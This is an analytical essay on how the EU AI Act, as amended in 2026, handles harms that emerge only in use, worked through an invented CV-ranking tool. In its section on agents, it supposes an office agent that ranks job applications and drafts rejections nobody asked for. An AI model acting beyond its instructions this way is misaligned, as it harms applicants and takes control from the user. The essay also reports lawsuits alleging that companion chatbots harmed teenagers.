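# The EU AI Act and Harms That Appear Only When AI Systems Are Used

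## What the AI Act requires and which harms arise only in use

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. It binds companies and public bodies that supply AI systems on the EU market or use them there, including firms based elsewhere. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026. It postponed the Act's central rules and changed some of them.

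The Act's heaviest duties must be met before a system goes on sale. However, some of the harm AI systems do depends on who uses them, on whom, in what numbers and for how long, which nobody knows at that point.

### The four tiers

The Act uses four levels of risk, which the European Commission explains with examples on its overview page, *AI Act*. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans. The Commission lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, which lawmakers added in 2026, has applied since 2 December 2026.

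Providers may sell high-risk systems only after meeting a long list of requirements. The Commission's examples include software that scores exams, credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, AI in robot-assisted surgery, and CV-sorting software for recruitment. A system qualifies as high-risk either through EU product law (Annex I of the Act) or through a list of sensitive uses in eight areas (Annex III).

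Systems in the third tier are subject only to transparency duties. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and whoever publishes a deep fake must label it. Everything else falls into the lowest tier, where the Act imposes no requirements. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission cites an estimate that 85% of AI systems would fall into this tier. The estimate dates from the drafting of the 2021 proposal, before large language models came into general use, so it is a weak guide to the 2026 market.

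The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind many chatbots. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

An AI system's tier depends mostly on its use and hardly ever on its technology. The same language model can rank job applicants in one product, which is high-risk, and sort a publisher's recipe archive in another, which has no duties to meet. The Act already takes account of use to that extent, but it relies on a description that the provider writes in advance. The legal term for the use described is "intended purpose". Article 3 defines it as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation describe them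 (AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archive copy of the 2024 text).

### Providers and deployers

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and the employer that buys the tool is a deployer. An employer that commissions its own tool and runs it under its own name is both.

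For high-risk systems, the AI Act places heavier duties on providers than on deployers. Before release, the provider must, among other things, set up a risk management system, govern the quality of its data, build in logging and human oversight, write instructions for deployers and register the system in an EU database. Many of the deployer's duties refer back to the provider's instructions. Yet the deployer, not the provider, knows the applicants, patients or borrowers and how busy its own staff are.

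### A method from product safety law

The Act takes this arrangement from the EU's rules for physical goods. Its ninth recital, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page reproduces, ties its rules to the New Legislative Framework, a set of EU laws from 2008 and 2019 on the marketing of products. The framework, as KAN's *The new EU Product Safety Regulation* explains, harmonises conformity assessment, CE marking, accreditation and market surveillance. (KAN is a German commission on occupational safety and standards.)

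A manufacturer of lifts or toys first shows that the product meets the EU's safety requirements, either through its own assessment or with a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for such checks. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark and may sell the product throughout the EU. Public authorities supervise goods on the market and can order dangerous products off it. The AI Act repeats this sequence for high-risk systems: requirements, conformity assessment, CE marking, release, then monitoring by the provider and supervision by a market surveillance authority.

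The method works well when the danger is in the product itself. A toy with no loose parts in the laboratory will have none in the nursery. Some of the risks of AI systems are also of this kind. In recital 37 of the 2026 regulation, the European Union describes the high-risk requirements as addressing "specific risks inherent to AI systems", and lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency.

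Bias does not fit neatly on that list because, according to Recital 9 of the same regulation, harmful bias can also result from what deployers do. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and a breach of the right to equal treatment often becomes visible only when someone compares outcomes across many people. Testers may not have those outcomes before the system is in use.

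### Harm arising in use

Harm arising in use is harm that depends on the setting, people, scale or duration of use, so nobody can observe it by testing the system alone. If a recruitment tool marks down every applicant with a foreign degree, a tester can find that fault using sample CVs, so it falls outside the definition. The Act's definition of risk can include harm arising in use because it combines the probability of harm with its severity, and both can change with where and how a system is used, even when the software stays the same. Such harm has six main sources.

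The most familiar cause of harms that appear only in use is a change in population or setting. For example, a hospital tests a skin cancer detection system on its own patients, most of whom have light skin. A clinic in another country then buys the system for patients with dark skin, and it misses more tumours even though the software hasn't changed.

People also come to rely on a system's outputs. A benefits officer who has seen fifty sound recommendations may approve the fifty-first without opening the file. The combined error rate of the officer and the system is then higher, even though the system's own error rate hasn't changed, because the officer has stopped checking for mistakes.

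An AI system's outputs can feed back into later data. If a forecasting tool sends police patrols to one district, for example, the patrols record more offences there because they are present to see them, and the next round of training data makes the district look even more dangerous. Lawmakers took account of this feedback in 2026 in the new Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The article does not require deployers, or providers of systems outside the high-risk tier, to look for bias.

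When many organisations rely on one system, their mistakes are no longer independent. A borrower whom one bank wrongly turns down can normally try another, but if every bank in town uses the same scoring model, they will all make the same mistake. The harm comes from every bank wrongly turning down the same people, even though each bank's error rate may look acceptable on its own.

Repurposing a system means using it for something its provider did not test it for. A shop might buy software to predict which staff will be free for which shifts, then use the predictions a year later to decide whom to dismiss. The Act covers some repurposing as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

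Finally, the system itself may change. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", and a provider can also alter a product remotely. If the maker of a customer-service chatbot replaces the underlying language model in June, the test results from March no longer describe the product customers use. Under the Act, an unplanned change after release is a substantial modification if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A series of small changes, each below that threshold, is harder to classify.

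Better testing would help with some of these harms but do little for others. A provider that correctly guesses the new population or purpose can test for it before release, but reliance, feedback and the dependence of many users on one system take time or a large user base to develop. The Act permits trials in real-world conditions before marketing, which bring the provider closer to the circumstances in which these problems arise. Such trials are temporary by definition, however, and a six-week trial will not reveal a habit that takes a year to form.

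### Collingridge's dilemma

The difficulty is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but does not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industries, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. The private car is the standard example. Few people in 1900 could have predicted what it would do to cities, and by 1970 the cities had been rebuilt around it.

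Collingridge advised favoring reversible decisions, watching for errors, and keeping them easy to correct. He did not think that better forecasting would solve the problem.

The dilemma is overstated as a general law. Some effects of a new system are predictable from older ones, and a provider can alter software far more easily than a city can move a motorway. Yet software also becomes entrenched. An employer that has dismissed half its recruiters after buying a ranking tool can't immediately stop using it. The AI Act concentrates on the early stage, when systems are easy to change but little is known about their effects, and adds monitoring, incident reporting and correction for the later stage. How well it deals with harms that arise in use therefore depends a good deal on these later duties and when they begin.

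### When the rules apply

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the main steps after the 2026 amendments:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties |
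| 2 December 2026 | The prohibition added in 2026; duty to mark synthetic content, for certain generative systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The 2024 text had set 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. In the recitals of the 2026 regulation, lawmakers explained that they delayed these dates because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were other guidance and the setting up of national supervisory authorities. They thought keeping the old dates would have raised costs more than the timetable could justify. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, supports their account of the authorities. It reported in July 2026 that only a handful of the 27 member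 states had notified the Commission of their single points of contact, almost a year after the deadline for designating authorities. The think tank also sees the delay as part of the Commission's wider push for competitiveness.

In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and at the latest 16 months (Annex III) or 12 months (Annex I) after the original dates. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the condition and made the latest possible dates the fixed start dates. Providers now know when the rules will start, but that may be before all the standards are ready.

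Systems already on the market get a further concession. If a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without new duties as long as the design stays the same. Only a significant change in design brings the system under the high-risk rules, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This is an odd trigger for harm that arises in use, because a tool can be sold to new customers, applied to a new population and used by staff who no longer question it without any change in its design.

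### The puzzle of Articles 72 and 73

Two of the duties that matter most here have an uncertain starting date. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. The 2026 regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include neither article. Read literally, the text therefore leaves both with the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in Section 1 and was postponed. The duty to monitor high-risk systems therefore seems to have begun more than a year before any system can be classified as high-risk.

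Official bodies mostly treat the two articles as postponed. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, states in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the duty to report serious incidents starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's timeline only implies a postponement. Its list of what authorities enforce from August 2026 includes general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy, but not monitoring or incidents. Before the amendment, the Commission told providers to expect the reporting rules from August 2026, in a consultation notice titled *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

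Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, reads the text the other way. According to its entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, both articles have applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of systems under Annex I, Section A, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The entry describes this date as brought forward. This reading has some basis in the text, because the 2024 version of Article 113 deferred the product route to August 2027 together with its "corresponding obligations", wherever they appeared in the Act, while the new wording defers only the named sections of Chapter III.

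Other experts leave the point open. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) stresses that the general date of 2 August 2026 stands and that lawmakers postponed only certain obligations and categories of system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) makes the same point. These statements are correct but consistent with either reading.

The case for postponement looks stronger. Under the concession for existing systems, the whole Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design later changes significantly. On the most natural reading, a system on sale today is therefore exempt from Articles 72 and 73. Lawmakers also gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which makes sense if the duties begin that December but would be strange if they had already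 applied for 13 months. For machinery, which they moved out of Section A, they asked for equivalents of both articles by 2 August 2028, to match the start of the other high-risk rules. But the plain wording of Article 113 still stands, so a maker of medical devices would be prudent to have a reporting procedure in place now. The provider of a recruitment tool, which falls under Annex III, can probably wait until December 2027, and until then the Act is unlikely to oblige it to find out what its product does to applicants.

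### An invented case: the CV-ranking tool

We can test each step of the Act on an invented example. A software company sells a tool that reads job applicants' CVs and ranks them. The company is the provider, and the 200 employers that bought the tool are the deployers. Each employer gets 300 applicants a year, 30 of whom belong to a minority group.

The tool therefore ranks 60,000 applicants a year across all the employers, including 6,000 from the minority. Each employer sees only its own 300. All these figures are invented.

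## Classifying a system before its uses are known

The company behind the CV-ranking tool has to work out the tool's risk tier before it signs up the first of its 200 employers. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, the provider makes this decision itself, without needing an authority's approval. It bases the decision on the use it intends, because nobody has used the system yet.

The most detailed guide to Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It was published on 19 May 2026, after the original deadline of 2 February given in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Secure Privacy. No final version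 seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But supervisors will probably start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that classifies its system differently should keep a record of its reasons.

### The product route

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is either a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires a third party to assess the product's conformity.

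Lawmakers narrowed the definition of "safety component" in 2026 because, according to the recitals, the old one risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience, improves performance or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety does not qualify.

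Suppose a lift uses AI to send the nearest car and shorten waiting times. That is performance optimisation, and the system is not high-risk. But if a fault in the same software could open the doors between floors, it is a safety component. The failure test depends on what happens when the system fails, regardless of what the provider intended or calls it. Annex III has no comparable test outside critical infrastructure.

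The CV-ranking tool is not a product under Annex I, so the company turns to the list.

### The list of uses

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
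- justice and democratic processes

Annex III covers only particular uses within each of these areas, and the European Commission treats its list of uses as exhaustive. In employment, point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems used to make decisions on promotion and dismissal, monitor staff, and allocate tasks based on behaviour or personality.

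Very similar software can be classified differently. A system that matches CVs with vacancies is high-risk if it gives recruiters a ranking of candidates. If it ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, and only the jobseeker sees the result, it falls outside Annex III because the jobseeker, rather than the employer, controls it.

A provider cannot lower a system's risk tier by keeping a person in charge, because in the Commission's view human involvement does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for a promise of oversight to exempt a system from those requirements.

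### Four exceptions, and profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system if it meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below come mostly from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews; confirming that a lawyer is on the bar register | Labelling documents as useful or less useful |
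| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing old hiring decisions with anonymised data | Auditing them by assessing the recruiters' personal traits |
| Preparatory task | Sorting degrees into standard categories | Scoring how well a candidate fits the job |

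The conditions are meant to pick out systems that do not materially influence a decision. A provider does not separately assess how dangerous its system is. The system is exempt if it meets any one of the conditions, even though some risk may remain, and is otherwise high-risk, even if it seems harmless. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

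That is hard to reconcile with one of the draft's own examples, which exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs and stores it in a database for recruiters to search. A search that finds 300 CVs has to list them in some order, and if recruiters open only the first page, that order determines which candidates they see. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission doubts that a system which ranks its inputs performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider relying on this example would be wise to check how its tool sorts search results.

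No exception applies if the system profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it may involve no judgement or prediction about them. The rule applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so a streaming service does not become high-risk by profiling its viewers to recommend films.

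The CV-ranking tool automatically processes personal data to evaluate applicants' suitability for a job. This is profiling, so the tool is high-risk without exception. In the draft, the Commission reaches the same conclusion about almost the same product, which produces outputs such as "top 5 candidates", even though recruiters may override the ranking.

That answer would be the same whether one employer used the tool or 200 did. Classification under Article 6 does not depend on how many people a system affects, so a tool that ranks 60,000 applicants a year (the invented figure) is in the same tier as one that ranks 30. The provider of a tool classified as high-risk must meet the high-risk requirements, but the classification does not show that a shared tool may reject the same people at every employer that uses it.

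### When real use departs from the stated purpose

There are good reasons to base a system's tier on its intended purpose. The provider knows that purpose before the first sale, can test the system against it and can document it for customers and supervisors. If the tier depended on actual use, which the provider cannot yet know, the provider could discover after release that the system should have had a conformity assessment beforehand.

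Classifying a system by its provider's description has a drawback, because customers do not always keep to that description. Reasonably foreseeable misuse does not normally determine whether a system is high-risk, although the provider of a high-risk system has to consider such misuse when managing risks.

An employer might use software sold for ranking suppliers' bids to rank CVs instead. The Commission accepts in its draft guidelines that software for judging tenders does not become high-risk just because it could in theory be used to choose between self-employed people. The employer probably changes the software's intended purpose by using it for recruitment, and would then become a provider under Article 25, perhaps without realising it. Under the 2026 amendments, a seller that has clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one does not have to hand over its documentation.

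Critical infrastructure raises a different problem, because a system's tier can depend on a fact about the buyer that the provider cannot look up. The Commission proposes to count a safety component as high-risk only if a member state has identified the organisation using it as critical under a 2022 directive. A fire alarm control system for data centres could therefore be high-risk in one building and unregulated in another. States and operators may keep the identification confidential, so the provider may never learn which of its customers are on the list. The Commission answers that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that critical operators can demand this in their contracts without saying why. This may work when the buyer is a power company with a large procurement department.

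### Systems sold for everything

Some providers describe no particular use, selling an assistant for "any task" or a platform for "every team in your business". Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines covers providers that present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission will treat the intended purpose of such a system as including high-risk uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, so the system is high-risk.

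A line in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this. If the contract forbids using the system for recruitment but the website shows an HR manager sorting applications with it, the website counts too. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documentation.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as creating, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may be hard to rebut. Many providers of general-purpose products advertise them for human resources or public administration. The presumption seems fair for these providers, since Annex III lists those uses.

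The Commission's position has a weaker legal basis when a provider says nothing about high-risk uses. Article 3 defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and it is hard to see how a provider specifies a use by not mentioning it. The Commission also considers which uses are foreseeable, which blurs the distinction it draws two paragraphs earlier between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A court might accept this approach as a way to stop evasion, or it might find that the Commission has added a test that lawmakers left out.

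Another limit of paragraph 12, which matters more for harm arising in use, is that a provider can satisfy it entirely on paper. If the provider excludes recruitment in every document and never promotes the system for that use, the system is not high-risk, even if half its customers use it to rank applicants and the provider could easily find out.

Lawmakers were stricter about "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. If the new prohibition had depended on intended purpose alone, a developer could have avoided it by calling its app a photo editor. Article 5(1a) therefore also covers systems whose design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse. This test depends partly on what a system does when people use it. Lawmakers could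 in principle use the same test for high-risk classification, but recognising a nude image is much easier than predicting which uses of an office assistant will endanger fundamental rights.

### AI companions, an unlisted use

Companion services let people hold long conversations with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, one of the best-known providers, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the service had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually charged relationship with a chatbot and had failed to protect him when he spoke of killing himself. Other families also sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several of these cases, so no court has decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

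These were American lawsuits, but we can ask what the AI Act would have required of such a service before it reached European teenagers.

Annex III does not list companionship. The nearest entry is emotion recognition, which covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a face or a voice. The Commission notes in the draft that language-based companions are not specifically high-risk but could become so if they are meant to read emotions from voice or video calls. The content of typed messages is not biometric data, so a companion that detects despair in a boy's messages is not high-risk, though one that detects it in his voice may be. The families' allegations concerned attachment over months, which can develop just as well in text.

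Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they materially distort a person's behaviour, intentionally or not, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission gave the example of human-like systems that foster unhealthy emotional attachment in children. A regulator could therefore use the ban against a companion service, but it would have to show that the system exploited the child's vulnerability and distorted the child's behaviour. Both are hard to prove when a teenager had other troubles. The ban also does not specifically require a provider that considers its product lawful to test it on young users, monitor what happens to them or register the product.

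The remaining obligation is the transparency duty for chatbots in Article 50. Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters' words were made up, but the families complained that children became attached anyway.

An unlisted text companion thus reaches the market under a rule that it must identify itself as an AI and a ban that authorities can enforce later. The classification step clearly fails here, because the alleged harm depends on a vulnerable user and months of use, both of which Article 6 leaves out. A tester who chatted with the same character for an afternoon might have found nothing alarming.

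### Are fixed lists risk-based?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Act falls short of the risk-based approach it sets out. In his view, such regulation should rest on evidence, weigh harms against benefits and consider each case, but the Act relies on closed categories that lawmakers fixed in advance, with little empirical support for where they drew the lines.

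Classifying a system before its uses are known can overstate or understate its risk. Under the Act, a simple program that a bakery uses to rank eight applicants for a Saturday job is high-risk, while a companion app with a million lonely teenagers among its users is not. The exceptions in Article 6(3) could have let providers show that a listed system is safe in its setting, but the Commission reads them as depending only on the kind of task the system performs.

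Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford was more concerned with evasion. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), she attributed much of the Act's weakness to lobbying by large technology companies and member states, and criticised its reliance on providers to assess themselves. She also noted that Annex III leaves out uses such as consumer chatbots, media recommender systems and most types of insurance.

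The Commission has closed some loopholes. It proposes to assess a system as a whole, so that a company cannot divide a ranking tool into five harmless modules and exempt each one. Market surveillance authorities can investigate a classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. A provider that relies on an exception must also document its reasoning and register the system in the EU database.

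However, the 2026 amendments shortened the database entry for exempted systems. It no longer includes the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, or the countries where the system is available. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but journalists, researchers and rejected applicants will see only which exception the provider chose. A provider that makes the stronger claim that its system falls outside Annex III altogether does not register it at all.

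Defenders of the list can fairly say that it gives certainty. Two companies selling CV-ranking tools can read point 4(a) and quickly reach the same answer. If each had to assess its own risk, the more optimistic company would gain an advantage, and supervisors would spend their time arguing about tiers. The Commission adds that a short list spares most AI systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens. This is a strong argument for having a list, but it doesn't show that AI companions, for instance, should be left off it.

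The other reply is that the list can change. The Commission reviews Annex III every year under Article 112 and can add uses to it through a delegated act under Article 7. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission must consider, among other factors, how widely a kind of system is used and whether it has already caused harm. Evidence from use therefore affects classification, but only later and for whole categories of system.

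Relying on this is difficult for two reasons. First, Article 7 lets the Commission add uses only within the eight existing areas of Annex III. Text companions fit none of them comfortably, so covering them would probably take new legislation. Second, that legislation could be slow. Article 112 requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas, and lawmakers would then have to act on the report. They can move faster when they want to, as they did when they banned nudification apps in the 2026 amendments, but they acknowledged in the recitals that such systems were already in widespread use by then.

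The Commission would also have difficulty getting evidence, because the duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents do not cover unlisted ones. It will therefore know least about the systems it might need to add to the list. Much of what the public knows about AI companions, for example, came from grieving parents and their lawyers.

### General-purpose models

A large language model has so many possible uses that it makes little sense to ask for its intended purpose, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of these models must document them and tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do, though the requirements are lighter for open-source models. If the CV-ranking tool runs on someone else's language model, the tool's provider depends on this information. The 2026 amendments also require the provider of a high-risk system and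 the model's supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give, even if the model is open-source.

Providers of the most capable models have further duties. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total calculation. The provider must notify the Commission, which can also designate models below the threshold. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to keep the model secure; and to report serious incidents.

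In the Act, systemic risk means risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the systems built on them. The definition therefore includes scale, which plays no part in Article 6. But the threshold is based on how a company trained the model, which indicates little about how people use it. A small model in a popular companion app may reach more vulnerable people than a huge one that only engineers use.

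The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up in 2025 with the Commission's support, spells out these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Under its safety chapter, providers should keep monitoring their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback, watching public forums for patterns of use, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and giving independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. A signatory that builds its own products on its model must also monitor the model in those products. These measures go well beyond what the Act requires for an unlisted system.

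The monitoring has a narrow purpose, though. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A company could monitor conscientiously for all four and never learn that recruiters using its model were rejecting too many applicants over 50.

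Someone must also act on the results of monitoring. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says providers should divide this work internally into separate roles for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signing the Code does not give providers a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research note.

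### Agents that choose their own tools

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in several steps, choosing tools such as a browser, a calendar or another AI system as it goes. The Commission mentions agents in its draft guidelines mainly to prevent evasion. If linked components together serve a high-risk purpose, they count as one high-risk system, and a component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption.

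This works when a company designs the chain in advance. If it sells a recruitment agent that collects CVs, scores them and invites the best candidates to interviews, the agent is high-risk, however many parts it has. Its purpose is known even if the exact sequence of steps varies.

An office agent is much harder to classify. Suppose a manager asks one to deal with an overflowing inbox that contains 40 job applications. The agent ranks the applications, drafts rejections to 35 people and schedules five interviews. Point 4(a) covers what the agent did, even though the provider never mentioned recruitment and the manager never asked for a ranking.

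If the provider advertised the agent for every kind of office work without excluding high-risk uses, the agent would be high-risk from the start under paragraph 12. If the provider consistently excluded recruitment, the agent probably isn't high-risk. It is also unclear whether the manager changed the agent's intended purpose by giving it a vague instruction, because the rule on changes of purpose is written for cases where somebody decides to use the system differently, and no person made that decision here.

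The agent may also have called an outside tool that extracts data from CVs, which its provider had properly exempted as preparatory. On the Commission's reading, that tool loses its exemption if it becomes part of a system that materially influences who gets the job. Its provider could not know this had happened, because the agent assembled the combination itself and may never do so again. The Commission should settle this case in the separate guidelines it is preparing on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

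In the meantime, a provider that wants its office agent to stay out of the high-risk tier would do better to block the agent from ranking or rejecting applicants, and check that the block works, than to rely on careful wording. The draft calls only for clear descriptions, but an agent acts on its instructions and permissions, which the sales material may not affect.

Supervision is also divided. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It would supervise the provider of such an office agent, while a national authority would supervise the employer using it. The two would have to share information to notice that the agent had begun selecting staff.

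## Foreseeing harm before release

Because the CV-ranking tool is high-risk, its provider must set up a risk management system under Article 9 of the AI Act. The 2026 amendments postponed this duty but did not change the wording of the article. A new paragraph in Article 2, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for regulated products where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

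### The steps of Article 9

The European Commission's *Article 9* page lists the procedure's four steps in full. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It then estimates and evaluates those risks and those of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Third, it evaluates any further risks that monitoring reveals after release. Finally, it adopts measures against the risks. The provider repeats this process throughout the system's life.

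The provider of the CV-ranking tool might find that it undervalues foreign degrees and estimate how many applicants this affects. The provider might also foresee that busy recruiters will open only the first ten CVs. A year after release, it might learn that some employers also use the tool for internal promotions.

Under Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider how much deployers are likely to know, the context in which they will presumably use the system, and whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

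The drafting leaves unclear whether a provider must reduce the risks of misuse or only evaluate them. The fourth step requires measures against the risks found in the first, which covers only intended use. Paragraph 5, however, requires the provider to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", and those include the risks of misuse. The more convincing reading is that the provider must reduce these risks, because otherwise there would be little point in evaluating them.

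### Risks that the provider may leave out

Article 9(3) limits the whole procedure to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. There is a good reason for this limit, since a software company cannot hire more recruiters for its customers. But it is not always clear which risks fall outside it, as some invented examples for the CV-ranking tool show:

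| Risk | What the provider could do | Covered by Article 9(3)? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool undervalues foreign degrees | Retrain and retest it | Yes |
| Recruiters open only the first ten CVs | Show suitable applicants in an unranked group | Yes |
| Many employers reject the same people | Vary the ranking between employers | Arguably |
| An employer has too few staff to check rankings | State how long proper checking takes | Only as far as information helps |
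| Older people stop applying because they expect a machine to reject them | Very little | Probably not |

How many harms Article 9 covers depends on what "technical information" means. If it includes a warning to the employer, most harms that arise in use fall within the article, and the provider must at least describe them. If it includes only facts about the software, the provider can leave out several of the risks in the table. The word "reasonably" also allows providers to argue that a measure would cost too much.

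A risk outside Article 9(3) does not count towards the overall risk that the provider must judge acceptable. The company could therefore conclude in good faith that the CV-ranking tool's overall risk is low while leaving out the harm that affects the most people.

### Judging the remaining risk

The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement or set a numerical threshold. The duty to manage risk falls on the provider, which usually makes the judgement without an outside check before sale. An earlier version would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, which is stricter than reducing them as far as technically feasible and accepting the rest.

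The provider must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This prevents the provider from changing them after seeing the results, but it still chooses them. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on such choices. It cites a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma. If two people in every 1,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate, but it would miss both cases.

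Recall, the share of real melanomas that the system finds, is a better measure for this purpose. But raising recall usually means sending more healthy people for further examination. Statistics cannot settle how many unnecessary examinations to accept for each melanoma found, because that is a question of values. The Act requires providers to document their metrics and explain why they are appropriate, but it does not prescribe any. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming European standard on accuracy to give guidance on procedure and leave these choices largely to providers.

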